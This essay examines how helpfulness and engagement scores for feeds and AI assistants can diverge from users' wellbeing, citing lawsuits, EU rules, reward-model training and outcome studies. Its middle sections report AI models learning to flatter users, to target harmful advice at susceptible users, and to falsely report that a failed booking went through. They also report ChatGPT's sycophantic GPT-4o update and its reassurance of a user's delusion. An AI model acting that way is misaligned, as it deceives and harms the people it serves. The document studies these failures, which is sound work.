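Sceptics point out that the link between teenagers' technology use and wellbeing is weak in large surveys. In *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use*, Orben and Przybylski (2019) analysed data on 355,358 teenagers in thousands of defensible ways, so that the result wouldn't depend on any single choice of method. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing (a correlation of about 0.06), and eating potatoes had a similar association with wellbeing.

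Haidt and his collaborator Jean Twenge reply that this mixes social media with television and other uses of screens, and boys with girls. They find a clearly stronger link when they look only at girls and social media. Something that explains little of the variation in wellbeing can also seriously harm a few people. If social media lowered the wellbeing of 1.6% of teenagers by half a standard deviation and did not affect anyone else, it would explain about 0.4% of the variation.

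The two sides also read the experiments differently. Ferguson (2024) combined 27 of them in *Do Social Media Experiments Prove a Link With Mental Health?* and found an average effect of 0.088 standard deviations, which he could not distinguish from zero. Haidt and Zach Rausch object that many of these experiments lasted a week or less, when people may just be missing their phones, and say that longer ones show a benefit from cutting down on social media. Ferguson's average is almost the same as the benefit in the first Facebook experiment, which its researchers treated as real and worthwhile, so much of the dispute is about how certain a small effect is and whether it matters.

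A committee of the US National Academies concluded in *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2024) that the evidence did not show social media changing adolescents' health across the population, though it accepted that some young people come to harm. This seems a fair reading of the studies. But Haidt's main claim is about a whole generation moving its social life online, and experiments that ask individuals to quit can't test that, because a teenager who quits Instagram still goes to school with classmates who use it.

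### American trials over addictive design

American courts have begun to rule on compulsive use of social media, although researchers have not yet agreed about it. Claims Journal's *Snap Finalizing Settlement to Avoid LA Trial on Addiction Claims* (2026) describes thousands of lawsuits in which young users and their families accuse social media companies of designing their products to profit at the expense of young people's safety. The companies deny the accusation.

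In the first of the Los Angeles cases to reach trial, a jury awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman. The jury found that Meta and Google had been negligent in designing and running their platforms and should have warned that the products could harm young users. In June, a judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta and YouTube appealed in July.

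The second trial did not go ahead. The plaintiffs, aged 16 and 18, said heavy use of Snapchat and other apps had contributed to their depression, anxiety and eating disorders. Meta, TikTok and YouTube settled with them, and in early November Snap was finalising a settlement during jury selection.

A jury in a case like this decides whether a company's conduct harmed one particular person, which no A/B test can determine. The verdict doesn't measure the average effects that researchers study, so the woman's case is compatible with Orben and Przybylski's 0.4% figure. The case also concerned the design of whole products, so it didn't isolate the effect of ranking from that of features such as notifications.

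In the largest settlement, Meta agreed in August to settle the claims of 47 states, about a week into a trial in Oakland (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, according to MLex (2026), and another $5 billion if other large social media companies adopt the same safety changes. The judge approved the deal that day (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*). Meta denied liability (Daily Journal, 2026, *Meta's $16.7B deal puts new limits on teens' Facebook, Instagram use*), so the settlement doesn't establish that its products harmed anyone.

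For children on Facebook and Instagram, Meta agreed to:

- a hard cap on daily use, with pauses
- no push notifications during school hours on weekdays
- stronger age checks and parental controls
- limits on features that invite comparison, such as like counts
- controls on bullying and on harmful material about eating disorders and self-harm.

Most of these terms limit how long children use the feed or what surrounds it. Only the last directly restricts what they might see, and none of them changes the score that the ranking is designed to maximise. A time cap should reduce compulsive use whatever the ranking does, but a child in Molly Russell's position could still see a lot of well-matched content within the limit if the content controls did not block it.

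### What European law requires platforms to assess

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) deals with recommenders more directly. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks of their services every year, and again before they launch a feature that is likely to affect those risks significantly. The assessment must cover:

- the spread of illegal content
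- effects on fundamental rights, including children's rights
- effects on elections, public debate and public security
- effects on public health, minors and gender-based violence, and serious consequences for people's physical and mental wellbeing.

Companies have to consider how their recommenders contribute to each of these risks, take reasonable steps to reduce them and pay for an independent audit every year. They must also offer at least one version of the feed that doesn't use a profile of the user, such as one sorted by date.

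The European Commission, which enforces these rules, made three preliminary findings about feeds in 2026. In February it objected to TikTok's addictive design. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains the Commission's view that endless new videos could put people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and promised to challenge them.

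In July the Commission reached a similar view of Facebook and Instagram. MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026) lists infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations among the features at issue. Fines under the DSA can reach 6% of worldwide turnover, or about $12 billion for Meta based on its 2025 revenue.

The third finding, on 6 November, concerns the ranking. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* says that the more people interact with one type of content, the more of it TikTok recommends, and that this can damage their mental health when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission faults both TikTok's assessment of this risk and its efforts to reduce it. The coroner in Molly Russell's case described the same mechanism.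 A recommender tested on past behaviour is supposed to recommend more of what people already interact with.

TikTok can contest the findings before the Commission makes a final decision. To defend its feed, it would need evidence that repeated exposure does little harm or that its safeguards work, and watch time isn't evidence of either. The DSA doesn't prescribe a measure of harm, so each company largely chooses its own. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request internal data from the largest platforms to study these risks, which gives outsiders some means of checking.

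## How AI assistants are scored for helpfulness

A recommender chooses from videos that already exist, so researchers can label the videos and count how often people see the dangerous ones. An assistant writes a new answer each time, so nobody can label it in advance. Developers therefore ask people which of two answers they prefer. They turn the choices into a score, train the assistant to raise that score, and compare the result with rival assistants.

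### From two answers to a score

Suppose someone asks an assistant whether to put ice on a burn, and the assistant writes two answers. One warmly and confidently recommends ice, while the other bluntly recommends cool running water for 20 minutes. A rater reads both and picks one.

Developers collect many such choices and fit a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer A has the score *a* and answer B has the score *b*, then

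P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*b* − *a*)).

If the ice answer scores 2 and the cool-water answer scores 1, the formula predicts that raters will pick the ice answer 73% of the time. A gap of two points would raise this to 88%.

The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%. This makes the scores even worse at recording harm than NDCG grades, which at least include a zero for a worthless page. No Bradley-Terry score means that the reader would have been better off without the answer. If both answers recommend ice, the better-written one still gets the higher score.

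The formula also doesn't account for how much each choice matters. Suppose 73 raters choose an answer that recommends putting ice on a burn because they slightly prefer its warmer tone, and 27 choose the other answer because they know ice can deepen a burn. The answer recommending ice still scores a point higher.

Developers then train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and predicts the score. For each pair of answers, training reduces −ln P(chosen answer beats rejected answer). This is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen answer one point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 if it scores it one point lower, so training moves the scores towards the raters' choices. The finished model can score millions of answers that no person has read.

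### What Meta asks its raters

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole process by which Meta trained the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. People use these characters mostly for entertainment and company. The paper contrasts them with general assistants, which users expect to be knowledgeable and truthful, so Meta's instructions to raters are an imperfect guide to what other raters are told.

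Some of Meta's raters read someone else's conversation and judge the last reply. Others chat with the character themselves and judge each reply as it arrives. Both groups rank pairs of replies by how engaging they are. Throughout the project, Meta also checks whether the character refused a reasonable request or fell back on a stock phrase. Raters can also rewrite poor replies.

Like a TREC assessor, a rater reading someone else's conversation judges the advice before anyone acts on it. The rater sees more context, though, because the conversation may show that the user is frightened or has already iced their arm.

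Raters often disagree about what is engaging. Nie and colleagues had three people judge each pair in a set, then trained reward models on the results. When tested against the verdict of one randomly chosen rater, the trained models were correct around 60% of the time, little better than an untrained model. On pairs where all three raters agreed, training raised accuracy from about 67% to between 71% and 73%. Testing only on unanimous pairs shows more clearly whether a model has learned raters' tastes, but it could also remove useful dissent. For example, if only one of the three raters knows that ice can damage a burn and therefore disagrees with the other two, the pair is excluded.

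### Training against the reward model

In the next step, the assistant writes several replies to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Meta's team did this one reply at a time, starting from fixed, partly finished conversations. The training therefore rewards a good next reply without accounting for its effects later in the conversation.

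Meta ran a seven-day A/B test on each new version of its AI characters, with two main measures. Breadth is how regularly people use the characters, averaged over everyone in the group. Depth is the average amount of use among people who used them at all. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised both, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth.

The exception, version 12, shows what can happen when training optimizes a proxy too heavily. The reward model trained on users' conversations scored it higher than its predecessor 70.7% of the time, an unusually high rate. But breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, had scored version 12 higher only 43.7% of the time. The team now treats a rate above 65% as a warning sign and aims for about 60%.

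Meta noticed this failure because it could compare the first measurement with a second, engagement. If version 12 had raised engagement while making lonely people lonelier, both measurements would have looked good. The company ran safety classifiers and adversarial tests on each version, but none of its published measures of success records how users were doing a month later.

### Leaderboards and automated judges

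Public leaderboards use the same pairwise method to compare assistants from different companies. On LM Arena, the best known, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two models and votes for one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. Such leaderboards use a scale like the one for chess ratings, on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes and a 400-point lead means winning ten votes for every one lost.

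Here, at least, the person who asked the question judges the answers. But visitors still vote based on reading the answers, and a vote on how to treat a burn counts the same as a vote on a limerick. A model could rise on the leaderboard by writing better limericks even if its first-aid advice got worse.

Companies care about how their assistants score. In *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, Tangermann summarises a Wall Street Journal report on a "code red" memo from December 2025. In the memo, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that "we should be at the top of things like LM arena" and called for "better use of user signals".

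People are too slow and expensive to judge every version of a model, so developers often use another language model as the judge. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) gives rough figures from earlier research. Human evaluation costs over $1,000 per thousand judgements and takes days, while an LLM judge costs $10 to $50 and takes hours. LLM judges' scores typically correlate with people's at 0.70 to 0.85, though this varies a lot by task.

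As with relevance labels, a judge that developers tune to agree with people will overlook what those people overlook. Developers can also use judges to measure tone. Meta used LLM judges to track the share of replies with a positive tone, which rose from about 45% to 60% over 15 versions, and the share that sounded preachy, which fell from about 25% to under 18%. Most people would welcome both changes, but a judge might well class "don't use ice, it can make the burn worse" as preachy or negative, and a developer who saw only the percentages wouldn't know which warnings had disappeared.

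### Scores for answers built from search results

When an assistant answers from documents it has retrieved, developers usually score the retrieval and the answer separately. Commey recommends measuring retrieval with recall and other standard search metrics, then checking whether the answer's citations support what it says.

Two common scores for an assistant's answer are relevance and faithfulness. To measure relevance, a language model reads the answer and guesses several questions that might have prompted it. The score is the average similarity between those guesses and the real question. Faithfulness is the share of the answer's claims that the retrieved documents support.

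Suppose the search system fetches the page that recommends ice, and the assistant writes, "Yes, put ice on the burn for ten minutes." The question is easy to guess from that answer, so the answer scores close to 1 for relevance. The page supports the answer's only claim, so it scores 1 for faithfulness. "These sources disagree, so ask a pharmacist" would probably score lower on relevance, because it could answer many other questions.

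Faithfulness is still worth measuring because doing so catches claims that the assistant has made up. It can also reveal a drop in faithfulness when developers try to improve something else. Commey added general-purpose rules to the prompts of two small open models. For one of them, Qwen 2.5, the number of answers that passed a small test of citations and content fell from 26 out of 30 to 9.

### Reactions and return visits

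Companies also collect judgements from users. ChatGPT users can give an answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and the app sometimes asks them to choose between two answers. This avoids relying on strangers as raters and costs almost nothing, but users are still reacting to what they have just read.

Nie and colleagues tried training models to predict several such signals, including whether the user would give a thumbs-up and whether he or she would reply within ten minutes. They found these models unsuitable as direct training targets, for reasons that include:

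- Users tend not to reward a clarifying question. They save the thumbs-up for the concrete answer that follows, so a model trained on thumbs learns to prefer long answers to questions.
- Users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the assistant is thanking them or wishing them good night, so the model learns to reward flattery.

Both findings involve errors in timing. Asking "How large is the burn, and is the skin broken?" may be the most useful thing an assistant can do, but a later reply gets the credit. Meta eventually used the predictions only to help choose training examples.

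Return visits are a slower signal than one pleasant exchange, but a better one, because a person who comes back to an assistant every day has presumably found it useful. But as with feeds, people can also stay away because they got what they needed.

### What came from search and feeds, and what did not

Some of these methods come directly from search engines and feeds. Others only resemble theirs.

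| Score for an assistant | Who judges | What drops out | Counterpart in search or feeds | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two answers | Often a paid rater | What happens to the person who asked | Relevance judgement | Likeness |
| Leaderboard vote | The person who asked | Anything learned after the vote | Survey about a post | Likeness |
| Predicted thumbs-up | Users who react | Later regret, and users who never react | Predicted likes | Probably inherited |
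| Daily return | Nobody, since it comes from a log | Why people return | Retention | Inherited |
| Retrieval score | An assessor or a model | Whether the sources are right | Recall and similar metrics | Inherited |

Pairwise comparison comes from statistics, so a rater's choice and a TREC assessor's grade share their omissions without one having descended from the other.

The evidence for inheritance is stronger for online measures. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, recalled that this was controversial among researchers, who didn't see why it mattered whether people used their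 work. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads*, citing The Information, reports that about 630 of OpenAI's 3,000 employees used to work at Meta.

The two fields are also starting to share data. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a language model on a Chinese platform's logs to predict whether a given user will like, share, save or dislike an item, so that these simulated reactions can guide reinforcement learning.

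Unlike a search engine, which can only rank pages that other people wrote, an assistant composes its answer. If every page about burns recommends ice, a search engine has nothing better to show, but an assistant can add a warning, ask how bad the burn is or decline to advise. This gives developers more ways to prevent harm, but it also gives training more ways to raise the score, because the assistant can write whatever the rater or user likes.

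Refusals are hard to score well. Meta's team counted refusals of reasonable requests and cut them from over 20% of replies to under 5% on users' conversations, which helped people who had asked for something harmless. But a rater choosing between a refusal and a fluent answer will usually find the answer more helpful, even when it is wrong.

### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (November 2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what might happen if a company trained an assistant directly on users' reactions. They trained small open models on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from another language model that played the users. The simulated users asked about personal problems, risky choices, politics and travel bookings.

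The models began with ordinary safety training and behaved well in nearly all cases. Within a few rounds, they learned to tell users what would earn a good rating, even when this encouraged people to harm themselves or others. In the booking task, the software failed and users reacted badly when told, so the model learned to say that the booking had gone through.

The most worrying result came when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful answers. The model learned to recognise those users from the conversation and behaved badly only with them, giving everyone else appropriate advice. This would barely change an average score, and a reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with those users.

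Paid raters are less exposed to this risk because a model usually has no information about the individual rater and can't tailor its answers to that person's weaknesses. Users know better than raters what they need, but relying on their ratings increases the risk because the assistant has more information about them.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies:

- They mixed standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the harmful behaviour hardly declined, but the models did better on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity.
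- They had an LLM judge remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and began to talk users out of booking, which the judge found harder to spot.

The experiment shows that such training can produce targeted harm, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. No real person gave feedback, and the researchers wrote the profiles of susceptible users to suggest gullibility or dependence, although the effect persisted when they removed those hints. They also describe one of their four settings as unrealistic. The models were far smaller than those people use today. Five months later, though, OpenAI found a milder version of the problem in a product with 500 million weekly users.

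### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was then ChatGPT's default model. According to the Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, OpenAI had already trained it on users' choices between pairs of answers. ChatGPT displayed these pairs millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on the choices did not do noticeably better on internal tests of science or reasoning, but people liked the model. Engineers kept using the method for later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

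OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines several reward signals during training, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For the April 2025 update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memories of past conversations and introduced newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

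Suppose a candid answer scores 2.0 on the main signal and 0.3 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering one scores 1.5 and 1.2. If thumbs ratings count half as much as the main signal, the candid answer scores higher overall, 2.15 to 2.10. If they count 0.6 as much, the flattering answer scores higher, 2.22 to 2.18. A small change in a weight can reverse which answer training favours, as it did in Facebook's feed.

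OpenAI then ran its usual checks on the update. The offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in the A/B test seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, known internally as HH, beat the other candidates on users' preferences and on how likely people were to return the next day.

Only the people who tried the model by hand had doubts. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, mainly in its tone. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's manner found it too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user, and that staff set up a discussion channel about sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but its required pre-launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. In deciding to launch, the company gave favourable numbers more weight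 than a few people's unease.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong with the model. As well as flattering people, it was validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. On Sunday night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

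The company's first explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) dates to 29 April, said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In the longer account three days later, OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised several changes:

- Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can now block a launch even if the A/B tests look good.
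- Sycophancy tests become part of the checks before release.
- Hands-on testers' opinions carry more weight.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who have agreed to give feedback.

This episode is strong evidence that a helpfulness score can rise while the product gets worse for its users, but it doesn't show how many people the update harmed, or how badly. OpenAI probably caught the problem quickly because the model flattered everybody, including users who found this absurd and complained in public. If the model had flattered only the people who wanted it, as in the simulations by Williams's team, fewer users would have had reason to complain.

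The rollback also didn't fully solve the problem. The version OpenAI restored dated from late March, and Altman described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Three of them died. Reports like these can't show how the same people would have fared with another model.

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced its default model, GPT-4o, with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Outside psychiatrists who compared the two judged the new model safer. Some users found it cold and said they had lost a friend. OpenAI planned to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when 0.1% of users still chose it every day. Fortune (2026) estimates that this could be about 100,000 people.

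### What companies now say they optimise

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave "having done what [they] came for", and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. It says it has changed how it uses feedback and is working on measures of long-term usefulness.

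This is a better aim than watch time, but daily return is one of the measures on which HH had won. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley told staff in October 2025 that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The Decoder relays a claim from The Information that engagement metrics were taking precedence in the final stage of training, with the aim of getting people to log in every day. The claim rests on unnamed sources and conflicts with the company's public statements.

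OpenAI was still judging itself by user numbers in 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) says that ChatGPT missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and was struggling to keep subscribers. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* reports record numbers of weekly and daily users, which could be true even if ChatGPT missed its target. It also argues that advertising can help people who are close to a decision. Any large consumer business tracks such figures, and a user target doesn't show which signals OpenAI uses in training, but it does give managers a reason to approve a version that brings people back.

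Nie and colleagues write that they optimise the models behind Meta's AI characters for engagement, and they present the rise in engagement as a success.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that every major provider should offer at least one mode that it trains and tests for users' long-term wellbeing, using outcomes such as regret or progress towards a goal. Users would opt in, choose whether the assistant should carry out requests, think with them or challenge them, and be able to overrule it. The main difficulty, which the paper acknowledges, is that these outcomes take time to appear, and measuring them requires following up with users, whereas a preference between two answers is available immediately.

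How much this matters depends on what people ask. Users can judge a redrafted letter by reading it, but they may not know for a year whether leaving a job was wise. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, reports OpenAI data showing that the work-related share of consumer requests has fallen from 51.6% to 32.2%, and that requests for advice now outnumber requests for writing.

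## Evidence that well-rated answers can leave users worse off

Some researchers have studied what people decide, learn or feel after rating an answer. To show that a well-rated answer left someone worse off, a study needs both the rating and the outcome, ideally from the same people, and a comparison with people who got a different answer or none. Very few studies have all of this.

### Advice that takes the user's side

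The closest evidence comes from studies of personal advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong. In each dispute, the forum had blamed the person asking, but GPT-4o had taken that person's side. Participants then read a reply that agreed with either GPT-4o or the forum.

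In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot's instructions, given in an earlier version of the paper by Cheng and colleagues (2025), were to treat whatever the person had done as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" for one group and as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" for the other.

Afterwards the same people rated the reply's quality and said how likely they were to use the assistant again. They also rated how right they had been and said whether they should apologise, do something to make things better or change their own behaviour. The table shows how much the sycophantic reply changed the average answer, in points on a seven-point scale. The last column combines the three questions about making amends.

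| Experiment | Quality of reply | Would use again | "I was in the right" | Willing to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or neutral tone | +0.64 | +0.83 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, reply said to be from a person or an AI | +0.90 | +0.96 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +0.46 | +0.61 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants in the imagined disputes also wrote a message to the other person. Among those who had read the critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the sycophantic one.

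Participants received sycophantic or non-sycophantic replies at random, so the sycophancy caused both the better ratings and the reluctance to make amends. A developer who chose between the two assistants by their ratings would pick the one that left people more convinced they were right in disputes where outsiders thought they were wrong.

Ratings can also change without a change in the answer's effect. In the second experiment, people who thought a human had written the reply rated its quality 0.64 points higher than those who thought an AI had. But the sycophantic reply swayed both groups' judgement by about the same amount.

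It is less certain that the sycophantic replies left anyone worse off, because the experiments had no group without advice and no neutral reply (Cheng and colleagues found that people often read "neutral" replies as approval). The difference could therefore come from flattery making people stubborn, from criticism making them contrite, or from both. In the live chats, the critical chatbot condemned everybody, presumably including some people who had done nothing wrong. The experiments also measured intentions, not whether anyone made up with a friend, and a missing apology first harms the person who was owed it rather than the user.

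Commercial assistants often flatter people in the same way. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 disputes in which the forum had blamed the person asking. On average, the models sided with that person 51% of the time. The tests ran between March and August 2025, so the figure may differ for current models.

### What Claude's users rated highly

The best evidence from real conversations comes from Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 without anyone reading them. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead users to believe something false, hand their moral judgements over to the assistant, or let it make decisions that should reflect their own values.

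Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software. The classifier is fairly rough. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a person's, but that is a loose test on a scale with only four levels.

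Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that users had actually been harmed. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, as when they ended a relationship because of a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed. In another 0.018%, they had acted in a way that seemed at odds with their own values. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and come back to say things like "it wasn't me".

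To compare this with ratings, the researchers classified a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025, so the rating and the sign of harm come from the same person in the same conversation. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a larger share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. But the share was well below average when users had acted against their own values or accepted a moral judgement that wasn't theirs.

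Many people in that last group had expressed regret, which probably explains their low ratings. Thumbs ratings therefore seem to reflect harm that users notice during the conversation. They don't reflect the harm of a false belief, because a user who still holds the belief doesn't know it is false and may be grateful for it.

None of this shows that Claude caused the beliefs, since people who already suspect a conspiracy may be more likely to ask about it and to rate agreement highly. Few users rate conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more sceptical answer. The method also misses anyone who regretted following Claude's advice but didn't return to say so.

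Sharma and colleagues also tested whether one of Anthropic's reward models favors disempowering answers, as users did. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited such answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to pick the best from larger and larger sets. The share of disempowering answers among those picked did not change much as the sets grew. This reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favor honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, was therefore safer than users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would suggest, but it gave users no real protection.

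In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter who lives near Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. Over the next three weeks, in about 300 hours of conversation, it wrongly convinced him that he had invented a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman, who analysed the transcript for the New York Times in August 2025, report that he asked for a reality check more than 50 times and that ChatGPT kept reassuring him. He gave up the idea after describing it to Google's Gemini, which told him it was almost certainly untrue.

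During those weeks, Brooks would have ranked among ChatGPT's most successful users by any measure of engagement. One case can't show how often this happens, and another chatbot helped him out of it.

### Practising with an assistant

Outcomes are easier to measure in education because students can be tested on what they have learned. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. The trial covered nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes, over four 90-minute maths sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with notes and textbooks. A second also had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, and a third had a version that gave hints but withheld the answer. All three groups then took a test without help.

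KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results, scaled here so that the first group's score is 100.

| Practised with | Practice problems | Test without help |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 100 | 100 |
| Standard chatbot | 148 | 83 |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 227 | about 100 |

Both chatbots greatly improved students' practice scores. But the standard chatbot left students knowing less than if they had practised without it, and the one that gave hints produced no gain that lasted until the test.

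The students' own impressions were also a poor guide to how much they had learned. KQED reports that those with the standard chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the hints thought they had done better on the test when they hadn't. They were judging their own learning, not the chatbot's answers, but a student who gave the chatbot a thumbs-up would probably have relied on the same impression.

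The standard chatbot also got about half the problems wrong, according to KQED. Current models rarely get high school maths wrong, which removes one source of harm but makes their answers more tempting to copy. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines many studies of university students, found no significant difference in learning between older and newer versions of ChatGPT, though even the newer ones are now well out of date.

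Adults at work can lose out in a similar way. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied 52 mostly junior software engineers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Some had an AI assistant for two coding tasks, others didn't, and everyone then took a quiz. InfoQ (2026) reports that the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the group without it 67%. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, which engineers need to catch an assistant's mistakes.

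The assistant didn't save much time. Its users finished about two minutes sooner, which could be chance. Those who delegated all their coding finished somewhat faster but learned less about the library. Others used the assistant in ways that kept them thinking, such as asking it to explain its code, and learned about as much as people usually do without one. Speed is the closest measure to a product score in this trial, and it was recorded for the same engineers who took the quiz. The trial therefore shows a loss of learning, but it doesn't show that users rated the assistant well despite that loss.

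Both trials tested participants soon after they practised. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that researchers should also test participants later, without help, and on new kinds of problem. The gap might shrink as everyone forgets, or grow as one group builds on what it learned.

Whether a lost skill counts as harm depends on whether the person will need it. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but is hardly worse off because they have GPS. A student who has to sit an exam alone is clearly worse off without the skills it tests. An engineer who loses coding skills but will always have an assistant may not be worse off, as long as somebody can still tell when the assistant's code is wrong.

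### Good medical answers and poor decisions

Developers often judge a medical assistant by how well it answers exam questions or written cases. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a high score means the assistant helps people. They recruited 1,298 British adults and gave each up to two of ten invented medical scenarios. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance.

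The researchers randomly assigned people to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the last group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the NHS website.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
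| People using their usual sources | roughly 45% | about the same as with the models |

The 45% is an estimate from the reported odds, which were 1.76 times as high for people using their usual sources as for people using the models.

When given the whole scenario, the models nearly always named a relevant condition, but in conversation with people they did so only 66% to 73% of the time, because people left out symptoms or the model misunderstood what they wrote. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information.

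People then failed to pick out the good suggestions. The model typically mentioned about two conditions per conversation, and 34% of them were correct. Of the conditions people listed, 39% were correct, so they chose only slightly better than if they had copied down everything the model mentioned. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

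This is strong evidence that a model's test score can be a poor predictor of how well its users will do. It is weaker evidence of harm, because people who used the models did worse than people who used their usual sources at naming the condition, but not at choosing the level of care, which matters more to a patient. It also isn't evidence about ratings, since the high scores came from testing the models alone, not from ratings by the people who chose badly.

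Nobody in the trial was actually ill, and the models date from 2024. Newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms, but a developer would have to test them with people to find out. The scores that made the 2024 models look ready did not reveal the problem.

### Companions and heavy use

People who use assistants for company often become very attached to them, so engagement is an especially doubtful sign of benefit for these users. It is also hard to tell whether AI companionship makes people lonely or lonely people seek it out.

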